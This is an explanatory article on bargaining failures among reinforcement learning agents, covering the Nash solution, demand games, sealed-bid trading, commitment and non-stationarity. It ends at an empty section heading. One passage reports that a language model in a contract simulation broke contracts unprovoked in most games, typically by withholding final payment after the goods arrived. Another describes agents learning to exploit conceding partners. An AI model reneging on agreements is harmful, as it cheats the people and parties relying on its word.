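# Why independent reinforcement learners struggle to reach agreement in bargaining

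## What are the agents trying to do, and what counts as failing to agree?

In bargaining, parties choose among deals that would leave all of them better off than no deal, but each party prefers a different one. Computer scientists study bargaining with artificial agents that learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeats a task many times and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned a high score. A typical experiment takes two such agents, scores each only on its own gain, and lets them bargain with each other thousands of times. Such pairs often do badly. Some reach no deal although a good one existed. Others settle on a deal that wastes part of the gain or gives most of it to one side, break the deal later, or can agree only with the partner they trained with. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

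### Surplus, disagreement and the Nash solution

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a study of language models that haggle by text, describes a buyer and a seller negotiating over a kilogram of rice. The buyer can get the rice on the open market for 2 dollars, and the seller can sell it there for 1 dollar, so any price in between is better for both than the market. The *surplus*, the total the two gain from a deal compared with no deal, is 1 dollar. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets without a deal, which here means trading on the open market and gaining nothing. At a price of 1.50 dollars, each side gains 50 cents. At 1.90, the seller gains 90 cents and the buyer gains 10, which is still better for the buyer than no deal.

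Moving from one of these prices to another always helps one party at the other's expense. Such outcomes, where nobody can gain without someone else losing, are *Pareto-optimal*. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences. An equilibrium is an outcome where neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy. A social dilemma such as the prisoner's dilemma is different because each party has a private incentive to betray the joint plan. In bargaining, as *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk and Asymmetric Information* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2020) points out, every party benefits from an agreement, and the difficulty is choosing one from many. Some experimental games combine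 both problems by letting the parties break a deal after making it.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for picking a single deal. Let u₁ and u₂ stand for what a deal is worth to each party, and d₁ and d₂ for what each gets without one. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the feasible deal, leaving neither party below its disagreement payoff, that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

In the rice case the product is (2 − p) × (p − 1) for a price p, and it peaks at 1.50. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived the rule from four general conditions on a reasonable solution. The parties never settle on a deal if another would make both better off. Changing the units in which one party measures its satisfaction does not change the deal they choose. Parties in identical positions gain equally. Removing deals that the parties would not have chosen does not change their choice. Only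 the product rule meets all four conditions.

Maximising the product of two agents' gains can select a different deal from maximising their sum, as Nash's numerical example shows. Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money to exchange, and each item has a value to each of them. Under Nash's solution, which maximises the product, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 8 to Bill and 9 to Jack, and Jack gives up a pen, a toy and a knife, worth 4 to Jack and 20 to Bill. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60 and the sum is 17. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise to 18, but the product would fall to 56.

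Nash assumed that bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about each other's preferences. A network trained from scratch begins with none of these advantages, and many experiments hide each agent's preferences from the other. Nash's solution can be used to judge the deals that learning agents make, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find it. Nash also saw that the bargaining process needed its own account. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) derives a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation as a game in which each player acts alone.

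### Three bargaining protocols

A protocol is the set of rules that turns offers into a deal or a breakdown. Under *simultaneous demands*, each party states a claim without seeing the other's, and a deal follows if the claims are compatible. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use a repeated version. In each round the buyer names a bid and the seller names an asking price, and if the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. If no round produces a trade, both get zero. Schmid and colleagues built a spatial version in which two agents claim cells of a grid by walking over them. If one agent steps on a cell the other has claimed, the episode ends and both receive −1.

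The smallest useful case is a demand game in which two agents divide 100 points and each demands either 40 or 60. If the demands total 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded. If both demand 60, both get nothing. Each cell below lists agent A's payoff first.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

In a *take-it-or-leave-it offer*, or ultimatum game, one party proposes a division and the other can only accept or reject it. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this gives the proposer all the power, because a responder who cares only about its own payoff does better with a small share than with nothing.

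Under *alternating offers with a deadline*, the parties take turns, and each may accept the last offer or reply with its own. If time runs out, both get zero. Some versions also penalize delay by multiplying the value of a deal by a discount factor each round. With a factor of 0.9, half of the pie is worth 0.45 in the second round and 0.405 in the third.

The way a deadline is set can change the game the agents are playing. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each, where neither agent knew how much the other valued an item. With a fixed limit of ten turns, the alternating game turned into an ultimatum game, because one agent could wait for its last chance to make an offer and then propose a lopsided division, which its partner had to accept or get nothing.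 Cao and colleagues removed the effect by drawing the limit at random for each negotiation, between 4 and 10 turns, so that neither agent knew which offer would be the last.

### How reinforcement learning changes behaviour

An agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In most work on bargaining, a neural network computes it. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, here one negotiation. The *reward* is the number the agent receives for what happened, usually its own payoff from the deal. Training consists of running episodes and adjusting the policy to raise the average reward.

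Many of the experiments use a *policy-gradient* update. In REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods of this kind, the program samples an episode and then changes the policy's adjustable parameters, θ, once for every action taken. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, sets out the algorithm, and without discounting its central step is

θ ← θ + η · G · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s, and moving θ along the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) makes that action more likely. G is the reward that followed the action, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The update raises the probability of actions that lead to high returns and lowers that of actions that lead to low ones, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes.

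In the demand game, for example, suppose an agent has one parameter θ, demands 60 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise demands 40. It starts at θ = 0, where either demand is equally likely, and its learning rate is 0.01. If it demands 60 and gets it, θ rises by 0.01 × 60 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the probability of demanding 60 rises from 50% to about 57%. If it demands 40 and gets it, that probability drops to about 45%. If both agents demand 60, the reward is zero and the policy doesn't change. Most programs therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, typically a running average of past rewards, as Cao and colleagues do. With a baseline of 30, the breakdown counts as −30, and the probability of demanding 60 falls to about 46%.

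Longer negotiations are also harder to learn from because the reward arrives only at the end. The update credits that reward to every offer in the episode, including poor offers when the episode happened to end well, so the agent needs many episodes to distinguish good offers from bad ones.

### Independent learners, and agents trained apart

That update uses only the agent's own experience, which makes the agent an *independent* learner. An independent learner runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of its environment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and most of the literature describe it this way. Independent learners are usually contrasted with joint action learners. According to *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019), a joint action learner learns from the past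 actions of all agents, while an independent learner uses only its own.

An independent learner can still observe its partner. Cao and colleagues' agents receive the partner's latest offer as an input at every turn, but they have no representation of the partner as something that also learns. The offer is one more fact about the situation, like the number of cherries on the table, so if the partner's habits change, the agent's environment changes for no reason that the agent can represent. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) traces slow adaptation and convergence problems to this *non-stationarity*. Researchers still use independent learning because it is simple, scales to many agents, and sometimes works well. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a survey, cites good results on a benchmark of battles from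 the computer game StarCraft.

Whether agents are independent learners is separate from whether they trained together. The negotiators in Cao and colleagues' work are independent learners that train together, each adapting to the other over hundreds of thousands of batches of games. In part of their work, Stastny and colleagues train agents with LOLA, a method that takes account of how the partner learns, so these agents are not independent learners. They then pair agents from different training runs that have never played each other. They call these agents "independently trained", but "trained apart" is less likely to be confused with "independent learners". The practical case they have in mind is two companies that each train and deploy a negotiating system without consulting the other.

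### Five failures and their measures

A report that two agents "failed to cooperate" may mean any of several things.

| Failure | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | Both agents demand 60 and get nothing | Agreement rate |
| Wasteful deal | Both demand 40 and leave 20 points unclaimed | Share of the maximum joint reward |
| Lopsided deal | The rice sells at 1.95 and the seller keeps 95% of the surplus | Split of the surplus |
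| Deal not kept | The buyer receives the rice and does not pay | Compliance |
| Deal only with the training partner | Two agents that each bargain well at home clash when they meet | Cross-play score |

The *agreement rate* is the share of episodes that end in a deal. It measures failure properly only when a deal was worth making. Miceli-Barone and colleagues guarantee this by drawing prices so that the buyer's limit is always above the seller's. Without such a guarantee, agreeing can be a mistake. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate supply contracts. Of 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement, but about 15% of the contracts failed to leave both sides better off than walking away.

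Cao and colleagues detect waste by dividing the two agents' combined reward by the largest total that the items allowed. In the demand game, two demands of 40 score 80%. A breakdown counts as zero, so an average of 75% over many episodes could come from perfect deals in three quarters of them and breakdowns in the rest, or from deals that always lose a quarter of the value. The measure also adds one agent's points to the other's, so a Pareto-optimal deal can score below 100%, as Bill and Jack's swap does with 17 of a possible 18 points, or 94%. For a single good with a price, any trade realises the whole surplus, so the measure adds nothing to the agreement rate.

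To measure the *split of the surplus*, Miceli-Barone and colleagues subtract the buyer's gain from the seller's and divide by the surplus, so an equal split scores zero and a rice price of 1.80 scores 0.6. The score has to be calculated for each deal, because if two agents each take everything half of the time, their average split looks even. A Pareto-optimal outcome can also be lopsided. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two Pareto-optimal outcomes, one with payoffs of 15 and 10 and the other with payoffs of 1 and 11. Few people would defend the second, but in closer cases the judgment depends on the welfare function, the rule used to rank outcomes for the group.

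Agents can win a larger share of the surplus while reaching fewer deals, or the reverse, so either measure alone can be misleading. In a pilot study in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), training on example negotiations doubled the models' share of the surplus but lowered their deal rate. Reinforcement learning afterwards brought the deal rate back up but reduced the share to about its original level. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports the buyer's share of the surplus on completed deals separately from the deal rate.

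*Compliance* matters where a negotiation stage precedes an action stage, in which the agents carry out the deal or break it. Sajja and colleagues tested it on 180 prepared contracts, pairing each language model with a program that keeps its side of the contract as long as the other party does. As a customer, the model GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 83% of its turns before any breach by the supplier. Yet it broke the contract unprovoked in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment once all the goods had arrived. One breach is enough to break a contract, so an agent that complies in most turns can still rarely complete a contract honestly. Some breaches are unintentional, because ingredients spoil and deliveries go missing in the simulation. Even the contract-keeping program fell short in 2.8% of games when it played the supplier.

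The last measure requires more than one training run. In *self-play*, researchers test an agent with the partner it trained with. In *cross-play*, they pair agents from separate runs, as Hu and colleagues (2020) do in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In a grid with one row and one column per run, the self-play scores lie on the diagonal and the cross-play scores lie everywhere else. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) treats a large gap between the average self-play and cross-play scores as a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training.

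The demand game shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose agent A learns to demand 60 and B to demand 40 in one run, and they learn the opposite in another. Both pairs collect all 100 points in self-play. If the pairs swap partners, the two agents that demand 60 get nothing and the two that demand 40 collect 80 points between them. The average total per pair falls from 100 to 40, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

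## Why does a self-interested agent ask for more than it can get?

Over-claiming in bargaining means making demands so large that they may be incompatible. Part of it comes from the payoffs and would remain even with a flawless learning algorithm. For example, two agents that both demand 60 of 100 points get nothing, but demanding 60 may still be the best choice for an agent that knows the rules and predicts its partner as well as anyone could.

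### The gamble in the 40/60 game

A demand of 40 always earns 40, while a demand of 60 earns nothing if the partner also demands 60. If the partner demands 60 with probability q, demanding 60 earns 60 × (1 − q) on average. This is more than 40 when q is below 1/3, so demanding 60 is the best reply unless the partner demands 60 at least a third of the time. Above that threshold, the best reply is 40.

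The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one agent demands 60 and the other demands 40, so they share all 100 points. In the third, the mixed equilibrium, each agent demands 60 with probability 1/3. Its partner then averages 40 points with either demand, so neither agent can gain by changing. Both demand 60 in one meeting out of nine and get nothing. In four meetings out of nine they split the points 60 to 40, and in the other four both demand 40 and leave 20 points unclaimed. Each agent averages 40 points, no more than it would earn by always demanding 40. But if one agent did always demand 40, its partner's best demand would be 60.

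Breakdowns become more frequent as the two demands move apart. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, considers the game in which each player may claim any share. Every exact division, such as 50–50, 70–30 or 80–20, is an equilibrium. There are also mixed equilibria, including one in which both players randomise between demanding 30 and 70. In this equilibrium, each player demands 70 with probability 4/7, so both demand 70 and fail to agree in 16 out of 49 meetings, or about a third.

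In all these cases, a demand of x earns x × A(x) on average, where A(x) is the probability that the partner accepts it. Raising the demand slightly gains a little in every negotiation that still succeeds, but loses all of x in the few that now fail. Suppose the most a partner will concede is equally likely to be any amount between 40 and 100 points. A demand of 40 is always accepted. A demand of 50 fails one time in six but earns 41.7 points on average, more than any other demand. An agent trained to maximise its average reward should therefore demand 50, even though some negotiations will fail.

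A proposer that knew its partner's limit exactly would have no reason to gamble. Rasmusen points out that in the standard model of alternating offers, a proposer can raise its demand without penalty up to the point where the partner would refuse, and beyond that point it loses everything. A fully informed proposer therefore stops just short, and the partner accepts.

Rasmusen's own model replaces this abrupt failure with a risk of breakdown that rises gradually, and neither player makes mistakes or has private information. Each of two players chooses a level of toughness. A player's share is its toughness divided by the total, and the probability of a breakdown is the total divided by 12. In the only equilibrium, both players choose a toughness of 3. They split the pie equally when they agree, but half of all negotiations fail, so each expects a quarter of the pie. Two very mild bargainers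 would each expect nearly half. If the risk of breakdown rises more steeply with toughness, the players choose to be less tough, and in one such version only 17% of negotiations fail.

### Bidding when values are private

In most negotiations the parties do keep secrets, because a buyer who revealed its limit would end up paying it. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a game in which a buyer and a seller submit sealed offers for a single good. In a common version, compatible offers lead to a trade at their midpoint, as in a single round of the haggling rule that Miceli-Barone and colleagues use. Suppose the good is worth v to the buyer and c to the seller, with each value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each party knows only its own value.

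Honest offers are not an equilibrium here, because each party's offer sets half of the price. In the equilibrium where offers rise in a straight line with values,

buyer's bid = (2/3)v + 1/12

seller's asking price = (2/3)c + 1/4.

The buyer's formula balances the money saved by bidding lower against the value of the trades lost. Given the seller's strategy, asking prices are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer lowers its bid b by a cent, it saves half a cent on each trade that still goes through, which happens when the seller asks between 1/4 and b. It also loses the trades with sellers whose asking price fell within that cent, each of which was worth v − b to the buyer. The gain and loss are equal when v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, and solving for b gives the bid above. The seller's formula follows in the same way.

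A buyer who values the good at 0.80 therefore bids about 0.62. That bid is high enough for 55% of sellers, and the buyer expects to gain 0.151. An honest bid of 0.80 would succeed with 82.5% of sellers, but the buyer would pay more each time and expect to gain only 0.113. Shading the bid can also prevent a trade that would benefit both sides. If this buyer meets a seller who values the good at 0.60, the seller asks 0.65 and they make no deal, although any price between 0.60 and 0.80 would have left both better off.

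Together, the two formulas imply that the parties trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. That happens in 9/32 of all pairs, or 28%, whereas half of all pairs have something to gain. The lost trades are the least valuable ones, however. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) calculate in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that the gap in values averages 1/3 over all pairs with something to gain. Among those that trade in this equilibrium, it averages 1/2. The average gain per pair is thus 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64, out of a possible 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, or about 84%. A researcher who looked only at the agreement rate would see 44% of worthwhile deals fail and overestimate the loss.

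The same rules also support far worse equilibria. If both parties refuse any price except 1/2, neither can gain by offering anything else, and they realise 75% of the possible gains. If the only price they accept is 0.9, they realise 27%. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports that the game has many equilibria of widely differing efficiency, but that human subjects in eight experiments captured a large part of the gains and behaved broadly as the linear equilibrium predicts. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) found that offers collected over 50 rounds agreed well with the equilibrium of Chatterjee and Samuelson, in which people shade their offers.

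### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Better rules could not rescue all of the missed trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite consider one buyer and one seller of one indivisible object. Each knows its own value and regards the other's as an independent random draw. Both draws come from continuous distributions, with some probability everywhere on an interval, and the two intervals overlap. Both parties are risk neutral, so they care only about their average gain. Under these assumptions, no bargaining procedure can have all of the following properties unless an outsider pays a subsidy:

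- Each party's strategy is a best reply to the other's.
- Neither party, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.

The theorem covers every procedure, with any number of rounds and any kind of message, because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both parties for their values in confidence, work out what each would have done in the game, and impose the result. If either party could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, which contradicts equilibrium. The proof therefore only needs to consider procedures in which neither party can gain by lying.

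A mediator could remove the incentive to lie, but only by subsidizing trade. It would charge the buyer the value c that the seller reports, and pay the seller the value v that the buyer reports. Neither party's report would affect its own price, so neither would have a reason to lie, and every worthwhile trade would go ahead. However, the mediator would lose v − c on each trade. With values uniform between 0 and 1, it would lose 1/6 per pair on average, as much as the entire gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

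They also prove that, for these uniform values, the linear equilibrium of the double auction yields the largest total gain of any equilibrium in any voluntary procedure. The maximum for self-interested agents is therefore 84%. If a pair of trained agents did better on this task, at least one of them could gain by changing its strategy, and further training on its own reward would tend to remove the excess.

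The assumptions limit where the theorem applies. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each with probability one half. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both are willing then achieves every worthwhile trade and gives neither side an incentive to lie. The theorem also does not apply to the haggling experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, because the buyer's limit there is always above the seller's, which independent draws from overlapping intervals cannot guarantee. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough. This helps ordinary reinforcement learners less than it might help people, because an agent that maximises its average profit is risk neutral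 unless the designer builds risk aversion into the reward.

### Commitment to a high demand

So far the agent could only guess at what its partner would accept and could not change it, but some bargainers can. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a house worth 20,000 dollars to its buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000 for the house. At a price of 17,000, the house would now cost him 22,000 in total, so he would walk away. A seller who can see the bet and prefers 16,000 dollars to no sale has to accept 16,000. The buyer gets the price that suits him best because he gave up his freedom to pay more.

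The seller can use the same tactic and commit to 19,000 dollars first. Schelling argues that the first firm offer wins if commitments are freely available and visible. If the parties bargain by letter, each may sign a binding demand before receiving the other's, and the sale then fails even though both acted sensibly. He sees a similar risk when union leaders stir up their members before wage talks, so that the leaders can no longer settle for less.

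Vincent Crawford turned this argument into a formal model in 1982. In the model, two bargainers choose simultaneously whether to attempt a commitment (Dutta, 2010, *On the Limits of Disagreement*). Each bargainer's cost of backing down later is private information. Disagreement can occur, and when a high cost of backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of it (Dutta, 2011, *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*).

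A simplified game shows how weak commitments can make disagreement unavoidable. Two agents divide 100 points, and each can announce that it will take no less than 60. With probability s the announcement sticks, and otherwise the agent can drop it. An agent that is free to back down gives way to one that is stuck and takes 40. Two free agents split the points equally, and two stuck agents get nothing. If s is below 1/5, announcing is the better choice whatever the partner does, because both agents are unlikely to get stuck at once. Both therefore announce, and they fail to agree with probability s². At s = 0.1 they lose one deal in a hundred, and each averages 49.5 points instead of the 50 it would get if neither announced. If s is above 1/5, the risk of both getting stuck is large enough that an agent facing an announcement does better to stay silent, so an equilibrium without breakdowns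 exists.

A trained agent can be committed to a demand even if nobody planned it. Once training stops, a policy that rejects every offer below 60 will keep rejecting them, whatever its partner does. A partner that is still learning therefore does best to offer 60, just as the seller of the house does best to accept 16,000 dollars.

### Learning to exploit a partner that concedes

If a partner gives way under pressure, tough demands succeed more often, so training an agent on its own reward favours them. Chang gave an early demonstration of this with small neural networks in 2020. The learning agent and a scripted opponent had 20 rounds to divide three goods, worth 1, 2 and 3 to the agent and 3, 2 and 1 to the opponent. Either could get at most 6, and the Nash bargaining solution gives each 4.

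The scripted opponents conceded on a timetable, whatever the agent did. At round t of T, the agent could obtain a fraction

(t/T)^(1/c) · d^t

of the full value, where c is larger for an opponent that concedes sooner and d is the discount factor. From this formula Chang derived the best moment to settle, which is round −1/(c ln d), or the deadline if that comes first. With c = 1 and d = 0.9, the agent should settle between rounds 9 and 10. Without discounting it should always hold out to the end.

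The agent had to discover this by trial and error. The network that decided when to accept began by accepting at random times. It earned more when it accepted later, so it waited longer and longer until it reached the deadline, where failure earned a reward of −1. Chang compares the task to cliff-walking, a standard reinforcement learning exercise where the most rewarding path runs along an edge. The network learned to accept a little too early.

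A second network, which made the offers, learned to make ones the opponent would refuse. This prolonged the negotiation while the opponent's demands shrank. Against an opponent that conceded at a steady rate, and with no discounting, the most profitable version averaged 5.05 of a possible 6. That left the opponent with at most 2.85 on average, well below the 4 it would have received under the Nash solution.

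The same training produced milder behaviour when the opponent responded to what the agent did. Chang tried two programs that repay concessions with concessions. One measured concessions only by its own values, and the agent pushed it to a division worth 5 to the agent and 3 to the program. The other also estimated the agent's values from the agent's offers and adapted its replies to them, and the agent learned to settle within about four moves, near the Nash solution. Discounting gave the agent a reason to settle only in the second case, so the difference between the two can't be credited to the programs alone. Still, both results fit the trade-off described above, in which the profit from a tough demand depends on how the partner responds.

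### Selfish and prosocial contract negotiators

In *Prosocial or Selfish?* (2018), Sunder, Vig and colleagues trained both sides of a negotiation and varied what each was rewarded for. Two agents decide which of six clauses to put into a contract. Each agent has its own value for every clause, with the positive values adding up to 12 and the negative ones to −12. The agents take turns proposing a complete contract and agree when one repeats the other's last proposal. The negotiation fails after 30 proposals without agreement. A network chooses how many clauses of the partner's proposal to change, and a fixed rule then makes the changes that help the agent most.

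A selfish agent's reward was its own score. A prosocial agent also received its own score, but only if the contract was Pareto-optimal and gave both sides a positive result. Otherwise, it received −0.5. Every agent received −0.5 if it failed to reach an agreement. Each pair shared one set of network parameters, with an extra input to indicate which side an agent was on, so the agents were not fully independent learners.

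Sunder and colleagues trained three pairs: two selfish agents, two prosocial agents, and one of each. They then matched agents from different pairs, using the higher-scoring agent from the selfish pair and from the prosocial pair. In the table, "Mixed" marks an agent from the third pair. The table gives averages over 30,000 negotiations, with scores as a fraction of the maximum 12 points. The best possible contracts would have averaged 0.70 per agent.

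| Agent A | Agent B | Trained together | Agreement rate | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | Prosocial | Yes | 96.2% | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Selfish | Selfish | Yes | 88.3% | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Selfish (mixed) | Prosocial (mixed) | Yes | 91.9% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Selfish (mixed) | Selfish | No | 59.0% | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Prosocial | Prosocial (mixed) | No | 98.0% | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Prosocial | Selfish | No | 90.0% | 0.44 | 0.75 |
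| Selfish (mixed) | Prosocial | No | 90.4% | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Selfish | Prosocial (mixed) | No | 93.0% | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The two selfish agents that trained together learned to agree in 88% of cases, but their scores were unequal, at 0.54 and 0.69. Sunder and colleagues explain that two stubborn agents could never settle, so at least one had to compromise. The result resembles the equilibria of the 40/60 game in which one agent demands 60 and the other accepts 40, although both agents had the same reward function and nothing in the task assigned either one the weaker role.

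Agreement dropped to 59% when the winner of that pair bargained with the selfish agent from the mixed pair. Each had learned to hold out against a partner that gave way, so neither gave way to the other. Unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the drop, because the other four pairings of unfamiliar agents all agreed at least 90% of the time.

Each agent in the selfish pair would have earned more by conceding as the prosocial agent from the mixed pair did. Against one selfish agent, the other scored 0.42, while the prosocial agent scored 0.50. In the opposite direction, the scores were 0.48 and 0.55. Against either prosocial agent, however, the selfish policies scored highest. As in the 40/60 game, an agent did best by conceding some ground to a tough partner and holding out against a soft one.

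Bargaining hard with people may gain an agent little overall. Sunder et al. had 38 colleagues play three rounds against each of four agents, two selfish and two prosocial. The selfish agents reached agreement in 74% and 72% of games, and the prosocial agents in 87% and 93%. The selfish agents outscored the human players, 0.58 to 0.44 and 0.61 to 0.39. Yet the prosocial agents earned almost as much, 0.58 and 0.57, and their human partners earned 0.62 and 0.57. The selfish agents got better terms when they reached agreement, but lost most of that gain in failed negotiations. The players earned a reward for each game in which they beat the agent, which probably made them less willing to accept a lopsided contract than someone who cared only about points.

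Sunder and colleagues also trained a fifth agent to choose, at each turn, which of the four trained agents should make its offer. Its reward was the sum of both parties' scores. It learned to open with offers from the selfish agent of the mixed pair and switch later to offers from the prosocial agents. It reached agreement with each of the four agents in 86% to 94% of negotiations, but both selfish agents still outscored it.

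### What better learning could remove

When agents have private information, some failures to agree follow from the payoffs and the distribution of values. In the uniform double auction, better training cannot take two self-interested agents past 84% of the gains from trade. To get further, a designer has to change the task by revealing information, adding a subsidy or altering the rewards.

Breakdowns are not inevitable when the payoffs are common knowledge, as in the 40/60 game, where two of the three equilibria have none. But each agent prefers a different one of those two, and the rules do not settle which agent should give way. A penalty for failure reduces the risk of breakdown without settling that question. If both agents lose 60 points whenever they both demand 60, demanding 60 is better than demanding 40 only when the partner demands 60 less than one time in six. In the mixed equilibrium,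 both agents then demand 60 in one meeting out of 36, compared with one in nine without the penalty. Chang used a penalty of this kind, as did Sunder and colleagues, so their agents had more reason to agree than agents that get zero for a breakdown.

Other losses in these experiments come from the learners. The two selfish negotiators reached agreement only 59% of the time, even though either could have raised its own score by adapting to the other. Chang's accepting network mistimed its decision most when the reward hardly changed between rounds, since a flat reward gives a learner little guidance about the best moment to decide. In the contract task, two prosocial agents sometimes adopted a clause that harmed both of them. In one transcript, a clause worth −1 to each side was added during the exchange of offers, and both agents accepted the contract. A selfish and a prosocial agent that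 trained together reached an optimal deal in 87% of all negotiations, compared with 82% for two prosocial agents, because the selfish agent refused such clauses.

A learner's behaviour can also lead its partner to claim less. When Chang trained two networks against each other, the receiving network at first accepted every offer. After about 1,600 rounds of training it began to let negotiations fail, both rewards fell to −1, and the proposing network then made more generous offers. Chang interprets the refusals as a non-credible threat, one that a perfectly rational agent would not carry out because doing so would also hurt itself. The reward curves do not rule out a simpler explanation, that the receiving network ran past the deadline while looking for better offers. Under either explanation, the proposer's best demand changed because its partner had stopped reliably accepting low offers.

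## What changes when both sides are learning at once?

Chang's proposing network had a problem that every independent learner has when its partner is also learning. The learner finds out by trial and error what each demand is worth, but that value depends on the partner's policy, which keeps changing during training.

### Why the environment shifts

Suppose one agent takes action a in situation s while its partner takes action b. The rules of the game fix the first agent's reward, R(s, a, b), and the probability that situation s′ comes next, T(s′ | s, a, b). An independent learner ignores b when it estimates what a leads to. What it experiences is therefore an average over the partner's policy π₂:

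r(s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) · R(s, a, b)

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The reward function R and the transition function T stay fixed during training, but the partner's policy π₂ changes. If the partner's probability of taking action b changes by Δ(b), the agent's average reward for taking action a in state s changes by Σ_b Δ(b) · R(s, a, b). The average transition probabilities change by the same sum with T in place of R, so both averages change with the partner's policy unless the effects cancel out.

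In the 40/60 game, let p be the partner's chance of demanding 60. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the value of demanding 60 falls from 48 to 30, even though the payoff table hasn't changed. In alternating-offers bargaining, a change in the partner's behavior also changes the transition probabilities. An offer that the partner accepts 70% of the time leads to another round in 30% of cases. If the partner becomes tougher and accepts it only 20% of the time, that figure rises to 80%.

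Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, derive the same dependence for the long-run value of a policy and explain which guarantees it removes. One is the guaranteed convergence of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation. After every step, the agent moves its estimate a little towards the reward it received plus the estimated value of what comes next. With a suitable learning rate, the estimates converge to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often. The proof requires fixed rewards and transition probabilities, so it still applies if the partner follows a fixed policy, even a random one. It doesn't apply if the partner is also learning, though two Q-learners may still converge.

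Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig and colleagues (2024), in *Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement learning in electricity market simulation*, trace the problem to a step in such proofs that requires each update to bring an estimate closer to the true reward. An independent learner keeps one estimate for each of its own actions, but an action has no single true reward because the payoff also depends on what the partner does. In the 40/60 game, the learner's estimate for demanding 60 moves towards 60 when its partner demands 40 and towards 0 otherwise. A table with one entry for each *pair* of actions has fixed targets, because 60 against 40 always pays 60. They prove that such a table converges if every update shrinks the error of the entry concerned and the agents keep trying the pairs whose estimates are wrong. In their simulated markets, an algorithm that estimates values from all agents'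 actions converged where its independent counterpart did not. Even with a perfect table, a bargainer would still have to predict its partner's demand to know what to demand itself.

Training can also settle on strategies that are not best replies. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues therefore measure an agent's *optimality deficit*, the extra reward it could earn by switching to its best reply while the others keep their strategies. Suppose two agents in the 40/60 game clash a few times early on, then settle on demanding 40 and stop experimenting. Each predicts a reward of 40 and receives 40, so its prediction error is zero. But either could earn 60 by switching, so each has an optimality deficit of 20.

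Stored experience can also mislead an agent whose partner is learning. Many programs save past episodes in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. Old episodes are as informative as new ones in a fixed environment, but they become outdated when the partner's behavior changes. Suppose half of an agent's saved demands for 60 come from a time when its partner demanded 60 with probability 0.6, and half are recent, from when that probability was 0.1. Averaged over the buffer, a demand for 60 earns 39 points, just below the safe 40, although it is now worth 54. The agent therefore keeps demanding 40 even though its partner now rarely demands 60. A smaller buffer drops old episodes sooner but gives noisier estimates. The buffer in Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues' experiments held a quarter of each run of 100,000 market rounds, so an episode could remain in use for 25,000 rounds.

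### Two learners in the 40/60 game

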